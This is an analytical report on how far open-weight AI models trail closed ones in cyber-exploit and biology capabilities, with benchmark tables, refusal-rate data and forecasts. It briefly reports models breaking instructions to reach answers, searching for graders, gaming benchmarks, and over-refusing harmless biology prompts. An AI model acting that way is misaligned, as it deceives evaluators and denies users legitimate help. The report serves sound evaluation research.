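GLM-5.3 narrowly led on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find known vulnerabilities. But every model in the table scored between 77% and 85%, so the benchmark no longer distinguishes them well. On the two exploit benchmarks, the best closed model's odds of success were about three times GLM-5.3's.

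In September 2026, Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al.) reported that GLM-5.3 can build complete exploits on its own, as the closed model Mythos Preview could when Anthropic announced it in April. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) collects the figures. GLM-5.3 produced a full exploit in 50 of 410 ExploitBench attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference well within sampling error. On a second benchmark of 100 tasks, GLM-5.3 succeeded on 4% and Mythos Preview on 6%, while GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.6 solved none.

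By this measure the lag was only four months. Anthropic has mixed interests in its own result, which shows a rival's free model almost matching one that Anthropic had withheld but also supports the company's argument that releasing such models openly is dangerous.

Epoch AI reached a longer estimate in October. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, ranks GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models on Epoch's Cyber ECI and puts it where the closed frontier stood 6 to 7 months earlier. The index works like CAISI's ability score but fits whole benchmarks instead of single tasks:

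predicted score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the steepness with which scores on that benchmark rise with ability. A benchmark that mixes easy and hard tasks has a small α. Epoch AI's *Domain-specific ECI* explains that the general index contains almost no cyber tests, so Epoch added 34 cyber benchmarks.

Later that month, *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits* (Ament, Edelman and Barry, 2026) reported a result outside the standard benchmarks. GLM-5.3 built working exploits for six Firefox releases, for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. In an earlier test by Anthropic, Mythos Preview had built working exploits from 8 of 18 Firefox fixes. The two tests chose their targets differently, so they can't be used to measure the lag between the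 models, but the GLM-5.3 result shows that an open-weight model can now do this kind of work.

Two findings make the scores less certain. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that, depending on the model, only 36% to 83% of the milestones reached on ExploitBench come from the flaw the task is about, so some models earn much of their score in a way the benchmark's designers did not plan. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes tests by the security company Irregular. GLM-5.3 succeeded at multistage attacks, but in separate tests it broke its instructions to reach the right answers.

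### Kimi K3.1 Pro in December

AISI built new ranges with better defences than The Last Ones. One of them, Doing Life, simulates a small company that follows basic security guidance, with up-to-date machines and continuously running antivirus software. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports the newest test, which compares K3.1 Pro, the strongest open-weight model, with an Anthropic model from June on three of these ranges. AISI treats the Anthropic model as the closed frontier of that month.

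K3.1 Pro completed the attack on Doing Life in 3 of 10 runs and Mythos 5 in 2 of 10, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *UK AISI says open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos 5* (2026). With ten runs each, the true success rates could be anywhere from 7% to 65% for K3.1 Pro and from 3% to 56% for Mythos 5. The claim that the two models are comparable rests more on their similar performance across all three cyber ranges than on this count.

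The lag is about four and a half months measured by the announcement of K3.1 Pro in October, or almost five measured by the release of its weights. AISI concluded that the gap had "broadly held" since July. Neither model completed AISI's hardest range, Zero Energy, and closed models had already advanced further by then. *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (Kovacs, 2026) reported on 2 December that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra had beaten the most difficult range AISI had built.

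According to Moonshot's launch post, as described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the company measured the model's ability to write working exploits and deliberately reduced it before releasing the weights. K3.1 Pro might otherwise have done better still. A lag in cyber capabilities now partly reflects what a developer chooses to release, as well as what it can build.

Price also affects what these success rates mean. *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* (Faisal, 2026) reports that a successful K3.1 Pro run cost about $42. In AISI's July tests, a full-length run on The Last Ones cost about $85 with Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4 Pro. Someone who can afford to repeat a run needs only one success. If K3's true success rate on The Last Ones were 10%, ten independent runs would have a 65% chance of at least one success. Low prices help less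 when a model always stops at the same step.

The table puts the estimates together, in order of the open-weight models' release.

| Source | Test | Open-weight model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI | internal tests | models from January to September 2025 | 6–10 months |
| Lyptus Research | time horizons | GLM-5 | 5.7 months |
| AISI | 70 short tasks | V4 Pro | 5 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | V4 Pro | more than 7 months |
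| AISI | 70 short tasks | GLM-5.2 | 4 months |
| AISI | The Last Ones | GLM-5.2 | almost 7 months |
| CAISI | four benchmarks | GLM-5.2 | about 4 months |
| Anthropic | full exploits | GLM-5.3 | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cyber ECI | GLM-5.3 | 6–7 months |
| AISI | three new ranges | K3.1 Pro | 4.5 months |

### Why CAISI and Epoch disagree

CAISI's figures suggest that open-weight models catch up faster in cyber, where they lag by four months, than overall, where they lag by six. Epoch's figures suggest the opposite, with a lag of six to seven months in cyber and an overall lag of four months in May.

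Part of the disagreement comes from the overall figures. Under the strict rule, which does not accept near ties, Epoch AI's estimate of the overall lag in May was 6 months, almost the same as its estimate for cyber. CAISI's overall estimate includes PortBench, a private test on which open-weight models do badly, while its four cyber benchmarks are all public. If open-weight models do better on public tests than on private ones in cyber, as they do elsewhere, CAISI's choice of tests shortens its estimate of the cyber lag relative to the overall lag.

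The rest comes from uneven progress in 2026. In April, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a major advance in building exploits, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. The closed frontier therefore rose sharply between February and April. If an open-weight model from August falls between the closed models of those two months in ability, its lag depends on the method of counting. Counting from the last closed model it matched, in February, gives about six months, while counting from the first closed model that beat it, in April, gives about four.

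Because frontier capabilities advance in steps, the measured lag also depends on when the open-weight model is released. GLM-5.2, released in June, matched a February model, so it was four months behind. GLM-5.3 came out two months later. If an index places it above the February models but below the April ones, its lag counted from February is six months, even though it is much stronger than GLM-5.2.

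The starting point for Epoch's count has a similar effect. Counting back 6 to 7 months from GLM-5.3's announcement gives January or February, before the jump. Counting back from Epoch's publication in mid-October gives March or April, around when Mythos Preview arrived, which would agree with Anthropic's result.

The two methods differ in how they scale scores, but this does not affect the lag in months. Epoch scales its cyber index to rise at the same overall pace as its general index, so the index cannot show whether cyber ability has grown faster than other abilities. The scaling changes the number of points between two models but not their release dates.

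Neither set of estimates is precise enough to show that cyber differs from other domains. Most of the 2026 estimates of the cyber lag are between 4 and 7 months, the same range as the stricter estimates of the overall lag. The longer cyber lag in 2025 is better evidence of a difference, because Epoch's average for the overall lag was only about 3 months at the time. However, AISI and Epoch used different tests and rules.

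### What exact checks explain

Being able to check results exactly was not enough for open-weight models to catch up in cyber capabilities. An exploit either works or fails, yet K3 did not build any full exploits.

GLM-5.3's gains suggest that open-weight models had lacked post-training on cyber tasks. Z.ai built GLM-5.3 on the same pretrained model as GLM-5.2 and attributes every gain to post-training. According to Axios, Z.ai had the model practise cyber tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding vulnerabilities. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, in the newsletter The Batch, reports that the model's ability to build exploits improved beyond what Z.ai had intended. GLM-5.3's odds of success on ExploitBench were 3.7 times GLM-5.2's, and the ratio was about the same on ExploitGym.

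The pretrained model did not change, so neither its size nor its stored knowledge can have held GLM-5.2 back on these tasks. The limit was probably the training environments or the amount of reinforcement learning in them. Finding a flaw is also the first stage of exploiting it, so practice at finding flaws may have produced the occasional successes that a model needs to learn from a sparse reward.

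K3.1 Pro fits the same explanation. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes it as K3 with substantially more post-training compute, spread over hundreds of domains. In AISI's tests, K3.1 Pro matched a closed model from June on harder networks, three months after K3 had fallen far short on an easier one. AISI used different cyber ranges for the two models, so the results do not measure how much the model improved.

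### Do closed models' safeguards slow the followers?

The Decoder suggests a different explanation for K3's weak cyber results, assuming the disputed allegations of distillation are true. Anthropic's safeguards block advanced requests for help with cyberattacks, so a data set of Claude's answers would contain many examples of programming and general agent work but few of advanced exploits. A model trained on it could match closed models on ordinary benchmarks without learning to build exploits. The versions of the American models that scored high in the joint test lacked those outer safeguards and are not available to ordinary customers.

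K3's scores fit this explanation. Fable 5's odds of success were only 1.3 times K3's on CyberGym, which tests finding flaws, but 7.5 times K3's on ExploitBench, which tests exploiting them. A developer that relied on Claude's answers would probably have collected more examples of finding flaws than of exploiting them, because defenders also need to find flaws.

A simpler explanation for this pattern is that K3 lagged by the usual amount. Exploit building jumped in April, three months before K3's release, so K3 would not be expected to have caught up yet. K3 beat GLM-5.2, which AISI and CAISI placed level with February's Opus 4.6, but scored well below April's Mythos Preview, so its cyber lag was between about three and five and a half months. Its 4.4-month lag on Epoch's general index falls within that range. The gap in points was very large because the closed models had improved so quickly,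 as they had on ARC-AGI-2.

Later models are harder to reconcile with a large effect. Only selected organisations had access to Mythos Preview, but GLM-5.3 nearly equalled it within about four months. GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, is among the companies that American agencies accuse of distillation, so it may have trained on other closed models' outputs. But the safeguards should have kept advanced exploits out of those outputs too. Neither the cyber lag nor the overall lag grew after closed developers tightened access in the spring.

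In April, *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* (Lebovic, 2026) questioned a White House memorandum's claim that distilled models do not replicate the full performance of the original. Lebovic gave the cyber abilities of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example of where the claim no longer held.

A weaker version of the hypothesis remains plausible. A developer that cannot copy exploit work from a closed model has to build its own training environments, as Z.ai did, and this takes time and money. The delay is probably short for a developer that sets out to build them, since GLM-5.3 came two months after GLM-5.2. It could be much longer for one with no interest in cyber.

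### Token limits and elicitation

Evaluators cap the number of tokens a model may use, and the cap has a large effect on cyber results. Lyptus let GPT-5.3-Codex retry the tasks it had failed, with 10 million tokens instead of 2 million, and the model's time horizon rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours. At a doubling time of 5.7 months, that increase equals about ten months of progress, more than any lag in the table except perhaps the longest ones from 2025. Some of the gain may come from the second try itself, since retrying only failed tasks could only raise the model's score.

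A change this large would distort the measured lag if it helped closed models more than open-weight ones. AISI checked this on its short tasks by raising the limit from 2.5 to 50 million tokens and running all 96 tasks. Each open-weight model still matched the same closed models. Token limits therefore probably do not explain the lag on short tasks, but AISI did not report a similar check on the ranges.

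Time limits can also mislead, because models run at different speeds. On ExploitGym, GLM-5.3 solved 105 tasks in two hours, while K3 solved 36 in two hours and 70 in six. Z.ai set the limits using typical speeds of 40 tokens a second for K3 and 115 for GLM-5.3. At those speeds, K3 produces about 860,000 tokens in six hours, roughly as many as GLM-5.3 does in two. The gap is therefore much smaller when the models produce similar numbers of tokens (105 to 70) than when they both have two hours (105 to 36).

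Weak elicitation probably makes the lag look slightly too long. AISI acknowledges that its July setup likely underestimated the open-weight models somewhat, because it made no special effort to get the best out of them. But training can improve performance much more. Better prompts would have to more than double GLM-5.2's ExploitBench score to match the gain from training in GLM-5.3.

### Long attacks

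AISI's July results suggest that open-weight models trailed further on long attacks. GLM-5.2 was four months behind on short tasks but almost seven months behind on The Last Ones, a long attack in which it kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI could not tell whether the model lacked the cyber skill for the next step or the ability to sustain a long plan.

As on other long tasks, small differences in reliability per step could produce these results. If every step carried the same risk of ending a run, GLM-5.2's average of 11 steps would correspond to a failure rate of about 8% per step, K3's average of 17 to about 4%, and the leading closed models' average of 28.5 to less than 1%. Real attacks have easy and hard steps, so these rates are only illustrations.

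K3's weakness at attacking networks is more likely specific to cyber than a general weakness at long tasks. In Moonshot's comparison, K3 slightly outscored the best closed model on SWE Marathon, but in the joint test it got only about half as far as the leading models when attacking a network.

The extra lag on ranges may also be shrinking. K3.1 Pro was four and a half months behind on the new ranges, close to GLM-5.2's lag on short tasks. However, this result covers only one model on three ranges, and AISI did not publish K3.1 Pro's lag on short tasks, so it is unclear whether a difference remains.

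## Biological capabilities

Testing a model's advice on a biological experiment can take a person weeks in a laboratory, whereas a program can check within seconds whether an exploit works. So most evaluations of biological capability measure something quicker. Researchers use "capability" in this domain to mean answering questions about biology, doing multi-step work on a computer, or helping a person succeed in the laboratory. Open-weight models score well on the questions and on some of the computer work. Few studies have tested whether models help people in the laboratory, and the results of those studies are hard to interpret.

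### Knowledge and troubleshooting

Most of the tests come from SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. Virologists wrote the questions for its Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which cover practical laboratory problems that researchers mostly learn to solve by experience. They left out explicitly hazardous material. Each question lists four to ten statements, and a model gets credit only if it picks every correct statement and no others. A question with five statements has 32 possible selections, so guessing rarely works.

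The American company Reflection ran four of SecureBio's tests on 13 open-weight models, including its own new model, Beam. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives the scores below, in per cent. The expert column shows a score equal to or slightly above that of a typical specialist.

| Test | Content | Experts | Beam | Kimi K3 | Best of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VCT, second version, text only | virology troubleshooting | 21.1 | 52.0 | 50.5 | 56.4 (GLM-5.2) |
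| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | laboratory work with pathogens | 31 | 61.0 | 60.0 | 61.0 (Beam) |
| Molecular Biology Capabilities Test | routine laboratory knowledge | 33 | 48.5 | 59.3 | 59.3 (K3) |
| World-Class Biology | research problems | 14 | 37.9 | 47.9 | 47.9 (K3) |

All 13 models beat the expert level on the pathogen and molecular biology tests, where the lowest scores were 48.3% and 43.2%, respectively. The experts' task was harder than the comparison suggests, because few people are up to date in every area a test covers. SecureBio reduced this problem on some tests by giving experts only questions from their own fields.

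The differences among the leading open-weight models are small. The text-only VCT has 107 questions, which gives each score a standard error of about 5 points, so GLM-5.2's lead of 4.4 points over Beam could be due to chance.

SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) has the most recent scores for closed models. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61% on both the original VCT and the second version, which SecureBio had made harder to pass with shortcuts. That is about 3 points more than GPT-6 Astra and about 5 more than GLM-5.2, which came out in June, five months before GPT-6.2 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's odds of success are about 1.2 times those of GLM-5.2, whereas on ExploitBench the best closed model's odds are about 3 times those of GLM-5.3.

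The two virology scores are not directly comparable. Reflection left out the 172 questions that need images and counted refusals as wrong answers, whereas SecureBio's VCT chart covers the full set and excludes refusals from its scores. Excluding refusals raises a score if the model would have got some of those questions wrong. Leaving out the image questions could widen or narrow the gap. Experts scored about the same on both sets, with 21.1% on Reflection's subset and 21.6% on the full VCT, but models may find one harder than the other.

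### Work on a computer

SecureBio's Agentic Bio-Capabilities Benchmark (ABC-Bench) gives a model a computer, software tools and a multi-step task. Reflection ran two of the benchmark's tasks, each with ten DNA sequences and three attempts per sequence.

In one task, the agent designs DNA fragments, and a program applies four checks to the result. Three open-weight models, including GLM-5.2, passed on every attempt, and 11 of the 13 solved all ten sequences at least once. Beam passed 23 of 28 attempts, or 82%. Reflection excluded two further attempts that ran out of time, and counting them as failures would lower the score to 77%. Open-weight models are close to saturating this task.

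The other task measures whether an agent could get a sequence past the checks that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. A jury of three models grades the answer because no simple program can. Scores were much lower on this task, with Kimi K3 highest at 46.2% and Beam at 27.9%. The jury grades only the computer work, so a high score does not show that a supplier would accept an order or that anything would work in a laboratory.

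These results fit the idea that open-weight models do best where a program can check the answer, but the judged task may simply be harder. They also don't measure the gap to closed models, because Reflection tested none. SecureBio reports 69.8% on Advanced Screening Evasion for a version of GPT-6.2 Astra without biological safeguards. That benchmark has a similar name to the one K3 was tested on but is a different test, so the difference of more than 20 points between their scores doesn't measure the gap between the models.

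Beam averaged 27.9% on the judged task, but 51.6% when Reflection counted only the best of three attempts at each sequence. This kind of inconsistency is a minor obstacle to a cyber attacker, who can repeat an attempt until the exploit works. But a person without expertise in biology would have three plausible answers and no quick way to tell which was best.

Beam and another model, Inkling 1T, also searched their computers for graders or expected answers to learn how the task would be scored, but found nothing useful. GLM-5.2 got a perfect score on the fragment task without such a search.

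### Helping people in the laboratory

In 2025 the research organisation Active Site ran an eight-week randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. Some could use AI models and the others had only the internet. All participants worked alone on hands-on tasks relevant to virology. The two groups' success rates did not differ significantly. Some readers thought this was because laboratory work depends on skills that text can't convey, and others thought the models of mid-2025 were not good enough.

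Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks. They looked closely at one task in which participants had to choose materials and a method before doing the laboratory work. A model should be able to help with those choices.

| Participants with access to AI models | Original coding | From the notebooks |
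|---|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 | 60 |
| Had materials that could work | 56 | 33 |
| Also used a method that could work | – | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 | 12 |

The original coding counted participants as having chosen correctly if the right materials were among those they had asked for, but many had asked for several and then used the wrong ones. Of the 56 people originally counted as choosing correctly, 12 succeeded (21%). After the correction, it was 12 of 29 (41%). So poor choices at the planning stage, often after wrong advice from a model, explain part of what had looked like a lack of manual skill. Some of the people who chose badly would probably have failed in the laboratory anyway, which is why Rodriguez and colleagues say the success rate could be "as high as" 41%.

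They also found that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle badly written questions better. They expect future trials to find more benefit, although better advice from models has not yet led to better results in a comparable trial. If they are right, trials of open-weight models would also find more benefit. CAISI rated the open-weight model GLM-5.2 level overall with a closed model from December 2025, so it is probably stronger than the models the participants used.

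The trial in Reflection's report directly compared two open-weight models but involved no laboratory work. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for a hazardous laboratory project, ten using an early version of Beam and ten using Kimi K3. An expert scored each plan against 14 weighted requirements.

| | Beam | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 10 | 10 |
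| Scored zero | 9 | 8 |
| Median score | 0 | 0 |
| Mean score | 0.4 | 6.6 |
| Highest score | about 4 | 56 |

The difference in average scores comes almost entirely from one person, who scored 56 with Kimi K3. The other nine in that group averaged about 1.1. One of the ten participants using Beam scored above zero, compared with two of the ten using K3, a difference that chance could easily produce. The high score may reflect K3's ability, an unusually capable participant, or both.

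Reflection acknowledges that the result is not statistically significant and concludes that neither model gives novices material help. The trial cannot support that conclusion because no group worked without a model. It could only have shown which model helped more, and the test was too hard even for that, since 17 of 20 people scored zero. One plan also met a good part of the requirements, which is a reason for caution because a developer worried about misuse cares more about the most successful user than the median one.

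The comparison is with K3 because Reflection judges risk by how much a new model adds to what people can already do with existing open-weight models. By that standard, a series of releases could each add little enough to pass, yet together produce a large increase in capability.

### Has anyone measured a lag for biology?

There appears to be no published estimate, in months, of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in biology. SecureBio's post *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* puts closed models ahead by "around 4 months", but this is almost certainly a general figure. The post describes a test of refusals and does not measure a lag. The paper behind it, *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026), cites Epoch AI's May estimate when discussing open-weight models' capabilities, and that estimate comes from Epoch's general index.

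Government evaluators do not give a separate estimate of the lag for biology. AISI estimated that open-weight models lag closed ones by 4 to 7 months in cyber. Its trends report puts the general gap at 4 to 8 months using outside data, and separately notes that models now outperform PhD-level experts at troubleshooting laboratory work. CAISI matched GLM-5.2 to closed models overall and in cyber, and its five domains include science but not biology as a separate category.

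The closest thing to a direct comparison is a study by the nonprofit SaferAI. It found GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on cyber and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. The reported gap is approximate and covers both domains together.

*Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs* describes how OpenAI trained a copy of gpt-oss to be as dangerous as possible before releasing the model in August 2025, to estimate what a malicious user could do with the weights. OpenAI used reinforcement learning on biological tasks and let the model browse the web. The copy still performed worse than o3, a closed model OpenAI had released more than three and a half months before gpt-oss, so gpt-oss was at least that far behind in this domain even after special training. OpenAI had an incentive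 to find that the risk was low, but it was also better equipped than most outsiders to increase the model's capabilities.

The open-weight models of 2026 are much stronger, and the VCT scores suggest that the gap in knowledge is now small. Converting that gap into months would be misleading because the closed frontier has been nearly flat. GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by about 3 points on the VCT, improved modestly on the pathogen test and did worse on the other two. A two-point change in an open-weight model's score can therefore move its estimated lag by several months.

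SecureBio has the data for a better estimate. Its public dashboard covers more than three years of models from nine companies, and its Bio Capabilities Index combines the results using the same method as Epoch's index. Combining this index with Epoch's rule for when a model has caught up would give a lag in months. That estimate would still mix knowledge questions with computer tasks, and it would not measure how much models help in the laboratory.

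### Why knowledge spreads easily

Much of the material on the knowledge tests is in published papers, textbooks and manuals, which every developer can collect for pretraining. A model can answer these questions well even if its developer did not focus on biology. Reflection designed Beam for coding, reasoning and agentic work, yet Beam has the top score on the pathogen test, with four other models within a point of it.

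GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3 offer a more controlled comparison because they share a pretrained model. The extra post-training that made GLM-5.3 much better at building exploits barely changed its score on a test of chemistry knowledge relevant to weapons, which Reflection measured at 77.5% for GLM-5.2 and 78.2% for GLM-5.3. Training in cyber skills would not be expected to teach chemistry, but the result supports the view that stored knowledge depends mainly on pretraining and changes little afterwards. The test covers chemistry rather than biology, and Reflection reports too few paired scores to repeat the comparison on every biology test.

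Model size may matter for the rarest facts, as it does in other fields. K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters, leads on World-Class Biology, a test that depends on highly specialised knowledge. It scores 10 points higher than Beam, which has 0.5 trillion. In virology, however, K3 ties with its smaller predecessor, K2.6, at 50.5%.

Distillation from closed models is a less likely source of these capabilities. Claude models refuse most questions about dangerous biology, so a developer could not have collected many answers from them, and open-weight models that depended on such answers should be far behind. However, the Virology Capabilities Test leaves out explicitly hazardous material, so a closed model might answer many questions like those on the test, which weakens this argument.

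### Why laboratory skill may not

Reinforcement learning needs a score for each attempt a model makes at a task. Reflection's main training run produced more than 100 million attempts in four weeks, or about 40 a second, and software or models scored them. No laboratory can test a model's advice at that rate. Testing eight attempts at each of 1,000 laboratory tasks would take 8,000 experiments, and a developer would usually want to repeat the tasks as the model improved.

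OpenAI also contrasts biology with mathematics, where researchers can check an idea without physical experiments. OpenAI and the start-up Red Queen Bio had GPT-5 propose improvements to a routine laboratory procedure and revise them over several rounds of real experiments. This is a reasonable way to evaluate a model, but each round yields only a handful of results.

Developers are looking for substitutes. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) quotes OpenAI's descriptions of three. In the first, the model must work through a simulated laboratory. In the second, it must invent methods for prediction problems in biology, and its predictions are scored against results it has not seen. In the third, it must estimate the chance that an experiment will support a hypothesis. This test uses 21 unpublished results that seven academics obtained in 2025 or 2026.

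Unpublished results suit a test because no model can have read them. They would also be valuable for training because they are scarce, since laboratories and companies hold them privately and failed experiments often go unpublished. Twenty-one results are enough for an exploratory test but far too few to train on. A closed developer with the money to buy or produce thousands could gain an advantage that followers cannot copy from public text. Open-weight models would then lag further behind in laboratory work than in knowledge. This is still a prediction, because no laboratory trial compares open-weight and closed models.

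### The gap in refusals

Open-weight models clearly lag behind closed ones in how often they refuse dangerous requests. SecureBio's BioTIER benchmark measures this with 542 prompts written by 15 specialists. When an ordinary user asks, a model should refuse the 398 prompts on high-risk topics and answer the other 144, which are harmless but sometimes borderline. Marshall and colleagues ran each prompt ten times on 52 models, and retested four closed models on 2 July 2026.

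| Model | Type | High-risk prompts refused | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | closed | 96.4% | – |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | closed | 94.9% | 95.0% |
| Grok 4.20 | closed | 80.2% | 68.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | closed | 67.2% | 52.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b | open-weight | 47.1% | – |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | closed | 45.5% | 73.5% |
| GLM-5.2 | open-weight | 33.4% | – |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | open-weight | 5.6% | – |

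Every open-weight model refused fewer than half of the high-risk prompts. Closed models also varied, and Gemini 3.1 Pro refused fewer prompts than gpt-oss-120b until Google changed its safeguards. The change raised Gemini's refusal rate by 28 percentage points within weeks, and almost all of the additional refusals came from a filter outside the model. Developers of closed models can add such a filter at any time because every request passes through their servers. Developers of open-weight models can publish a filter alongside the model but cannot make anyone use it.

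The benchmark measures only whether a model gives the substance of what the prompt asks for. It does not measure whether the answer is correct or test attempts to get around a refusal. A low score therefore suggests that a model is permissive, but does not prove that its help is useful.

Newer American open-weight models refuse more. In Reflection's own run of the benchmark, Muse Glimmer refused 77.1% of the high-risk prompts and Beam refused 64.6%, while ten of the 13 models refused 35.9% or fewer. These figures aren't comparable with those in the table above. Reflection measured 61.3% for gpt-oss-120b, 14 points more than Marshall and colleagues did, probably because it used different judge models and settings.

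Refusals also hinder legitimate work. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered only 76.3% of the harmless prompts, while most models answered more than 98%. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) found that Claude Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless prompts on 29 October and 56.7% a week later, when it still refused about 99% of the high-risk prompts.

Researchers who meet these refusals can turn to open-weight models. In bede.im's *Asking open models about molecular biology* (2026), a researcher asked several models a question about preparing clinical samples, and a colleague with expertise in the subject graded the answers. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek's V4 Pro each got 85%, Claude Opus 5 got 75%, and Opus 5.5 refused to answer. The test used only one question and one grader, but it shows how a safeguard can push ordinary users towards models without one.

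### Leaving knowledge out of the training data

Refusals do not remove what a model has learned, so the knowledge remains if someone trains the refusals away. Beam, for example, refuses more high-risk prompts than most open-weight models and still has the best score on the pathogen test.

A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. Before pretraining, a classifier (a program that sorts documents) removes text on the most dangerous topics, and the developer trains the model on the rest. Someone who later strips out the model's refusals gets little dangerous information from it and has to supply the missing material.

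Marshall and colleagues recommend removing from training data only their highest-risk category, which they describe as a very small part of biology. They would leave ordinary dual-use research in the data and give verified scientists access to it. Reflection has not removed that highest-risk category from Beam's pretraining data. It removed sexual content and sensitive personal information, and it plans filters for particular kinds of harm in later models.

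Filtering training data should work best on rare, specific facts, because a model recalls them only if they appear often enough in the data. It should work less well on general laboratory skills, because the same techniques appear throughout harmless research.

The filter also has to distinguish dangerous documents from harmless ones on similar topics. The over-cautious models in BioTIER mostly went wrong on harmless questions close to a dangerous topic, and a classifier for training data would face the same difficulty across trillions of words. A wrong refusal inconveniences one user and the developer can correct it the next week, but if the filter wrongly removes a document before pretraining, the developer can fill the gap only with more training.

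Determined users can also get around a filter by training the model on the missing text, if they can find it, or by letting the model search for it, as OpenAI did when it gave its deliberately dangerous version of gpt-oss a web browser. A filter therefore raises the skill and effort an attacker needs, especially when the missing information is hard to find.

The effect of filtering on the spread of knowledge also depends on how many developers adopt it. DeepSeek-V3.1 alone gave substantive answers to 379 of the 398 high-risk prompts in BioTIER, and using six models raised the total only to 388. One developer's filter changes little for a person who can choose another model, and filters applied now don't change weights that people have already downloaded.

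## Forecasting when open-weight models reach a dangerous capability

The usual way to forecast when an open-weight model will have a dangerous capability is to take the date when a closed model first showed it and add the average lag:

t(open) = t(closed) + L.

Adding the typical past lag to the date a closed model reached the capability works as a forecast only if that date is public, the lag in this domain and at this level of difficulty resembles past lags, and a developer able to match the closed model is willing to publish its own model's weights. Even then, the forecast gives only a release date. An attack also requires someone to obtain the model, run it and succeed.

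### The forecast for Mythos Preview

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the closed model behind that spring's jump in cyber ability. Adding the lag of 4 to 7 months that AISI reported for open-weight models gives a window of 7 August to 7 November for them to match it. AISI published the lag in July, before the strongest open-weight cyber models came out, so later releases are a fair test of the forecast. AISI warned, however, that its result did not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the spring jump.

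The date on which open-weight models caught up depends on what counts as catching up.

| Sign of having caught up with Mythos Preview | Open-weight model | Weights published | Months after 7 April |
|---|---|---|---|
| One complete attack on The Last Ones in ten runs | Kimi K3 | 27 July | 3.6 |
| Full exploits about as often on ExploitBench | GLM-5.3 | 28 August | 4.7 |
| Level with Mythos 5, a closed model from June, on three harder ranges | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 4 November | 6.9 |

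GLM-5.3 and K3.1 Pro fall inside the window, and K3 came 11 days before it. K3's result is weak evidence, because a later version of Mythos Preview completed the same attack in 6 of 10 runs. K3.1 Pro's date is probably too late, because Mythos 5 came out two months after Mythos Preview, and an earlier open-weight model may have matched Mythos Preview.

The comparison is incomplete. Mythos Preview also completed Cooling Tower, AISI's second range, in 3 of 10 runs, but AISI has not published a result for an open-weight model on that range. There is also no open-weight equivalent of the work that Fasano and colleagues describe, in which selected defenders used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software.

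The forecast also looks better with July's lag estimate than it would have in April. AISI's internal estimate for most of 2025 was a lag of 6 to 10 months, which would have put the window between October 2026 and February 2027. GLM-5.3's weights were released almost six weeks before that window opened. Epoch AI's average lag of 3.5 months, from its general index, would have predicted a release in late July, about five weeks too early. One successful forecast is therefore weak evidence for how wide the window should be.

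### Converting months into task length

A lag in months is hard to interpret without knowing how fast ability grows. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gives a growth rate for cyber ability. AISI estimated how long its short cyber tasks would take a human expert, timing people on more than a third of them, and calculated the length of task each model completes 80% of the time. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, that length was 16 minutes. In February 2026, AISI estimated that the length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024.

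If task length doubles every D months, a model L months behind completes tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/D). The table lists this factor for three estimates of D.

| Doubling time | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 7 months |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months (AISI, November 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| 5.7 months (Lyptus Research) | 1.6 | 2.3 |
| 4.7 months (AISI, February 2026) | 1.8 | 2.8 |

By AISI's later estimate, when the best closed model can do a task that takes an expert eight hours, the best open-weight model can do one that takes roughly three to four and a half hours. The estimated lag is fairly stable, staying between 4.1 and 5.0 months when AISI leaves out any single model.

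The factor is larger just after a jump. Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the earlier trend in building exploits. If its task length was ahead by the same amount, an open-weight model 4 to 7 months behind the trend was 11 to 14 months of progress behind Mythos Preview, which is a factor of 5 to 8 in task length. The same lag in months can therefore correspond to a modest or a very large difference in ability.

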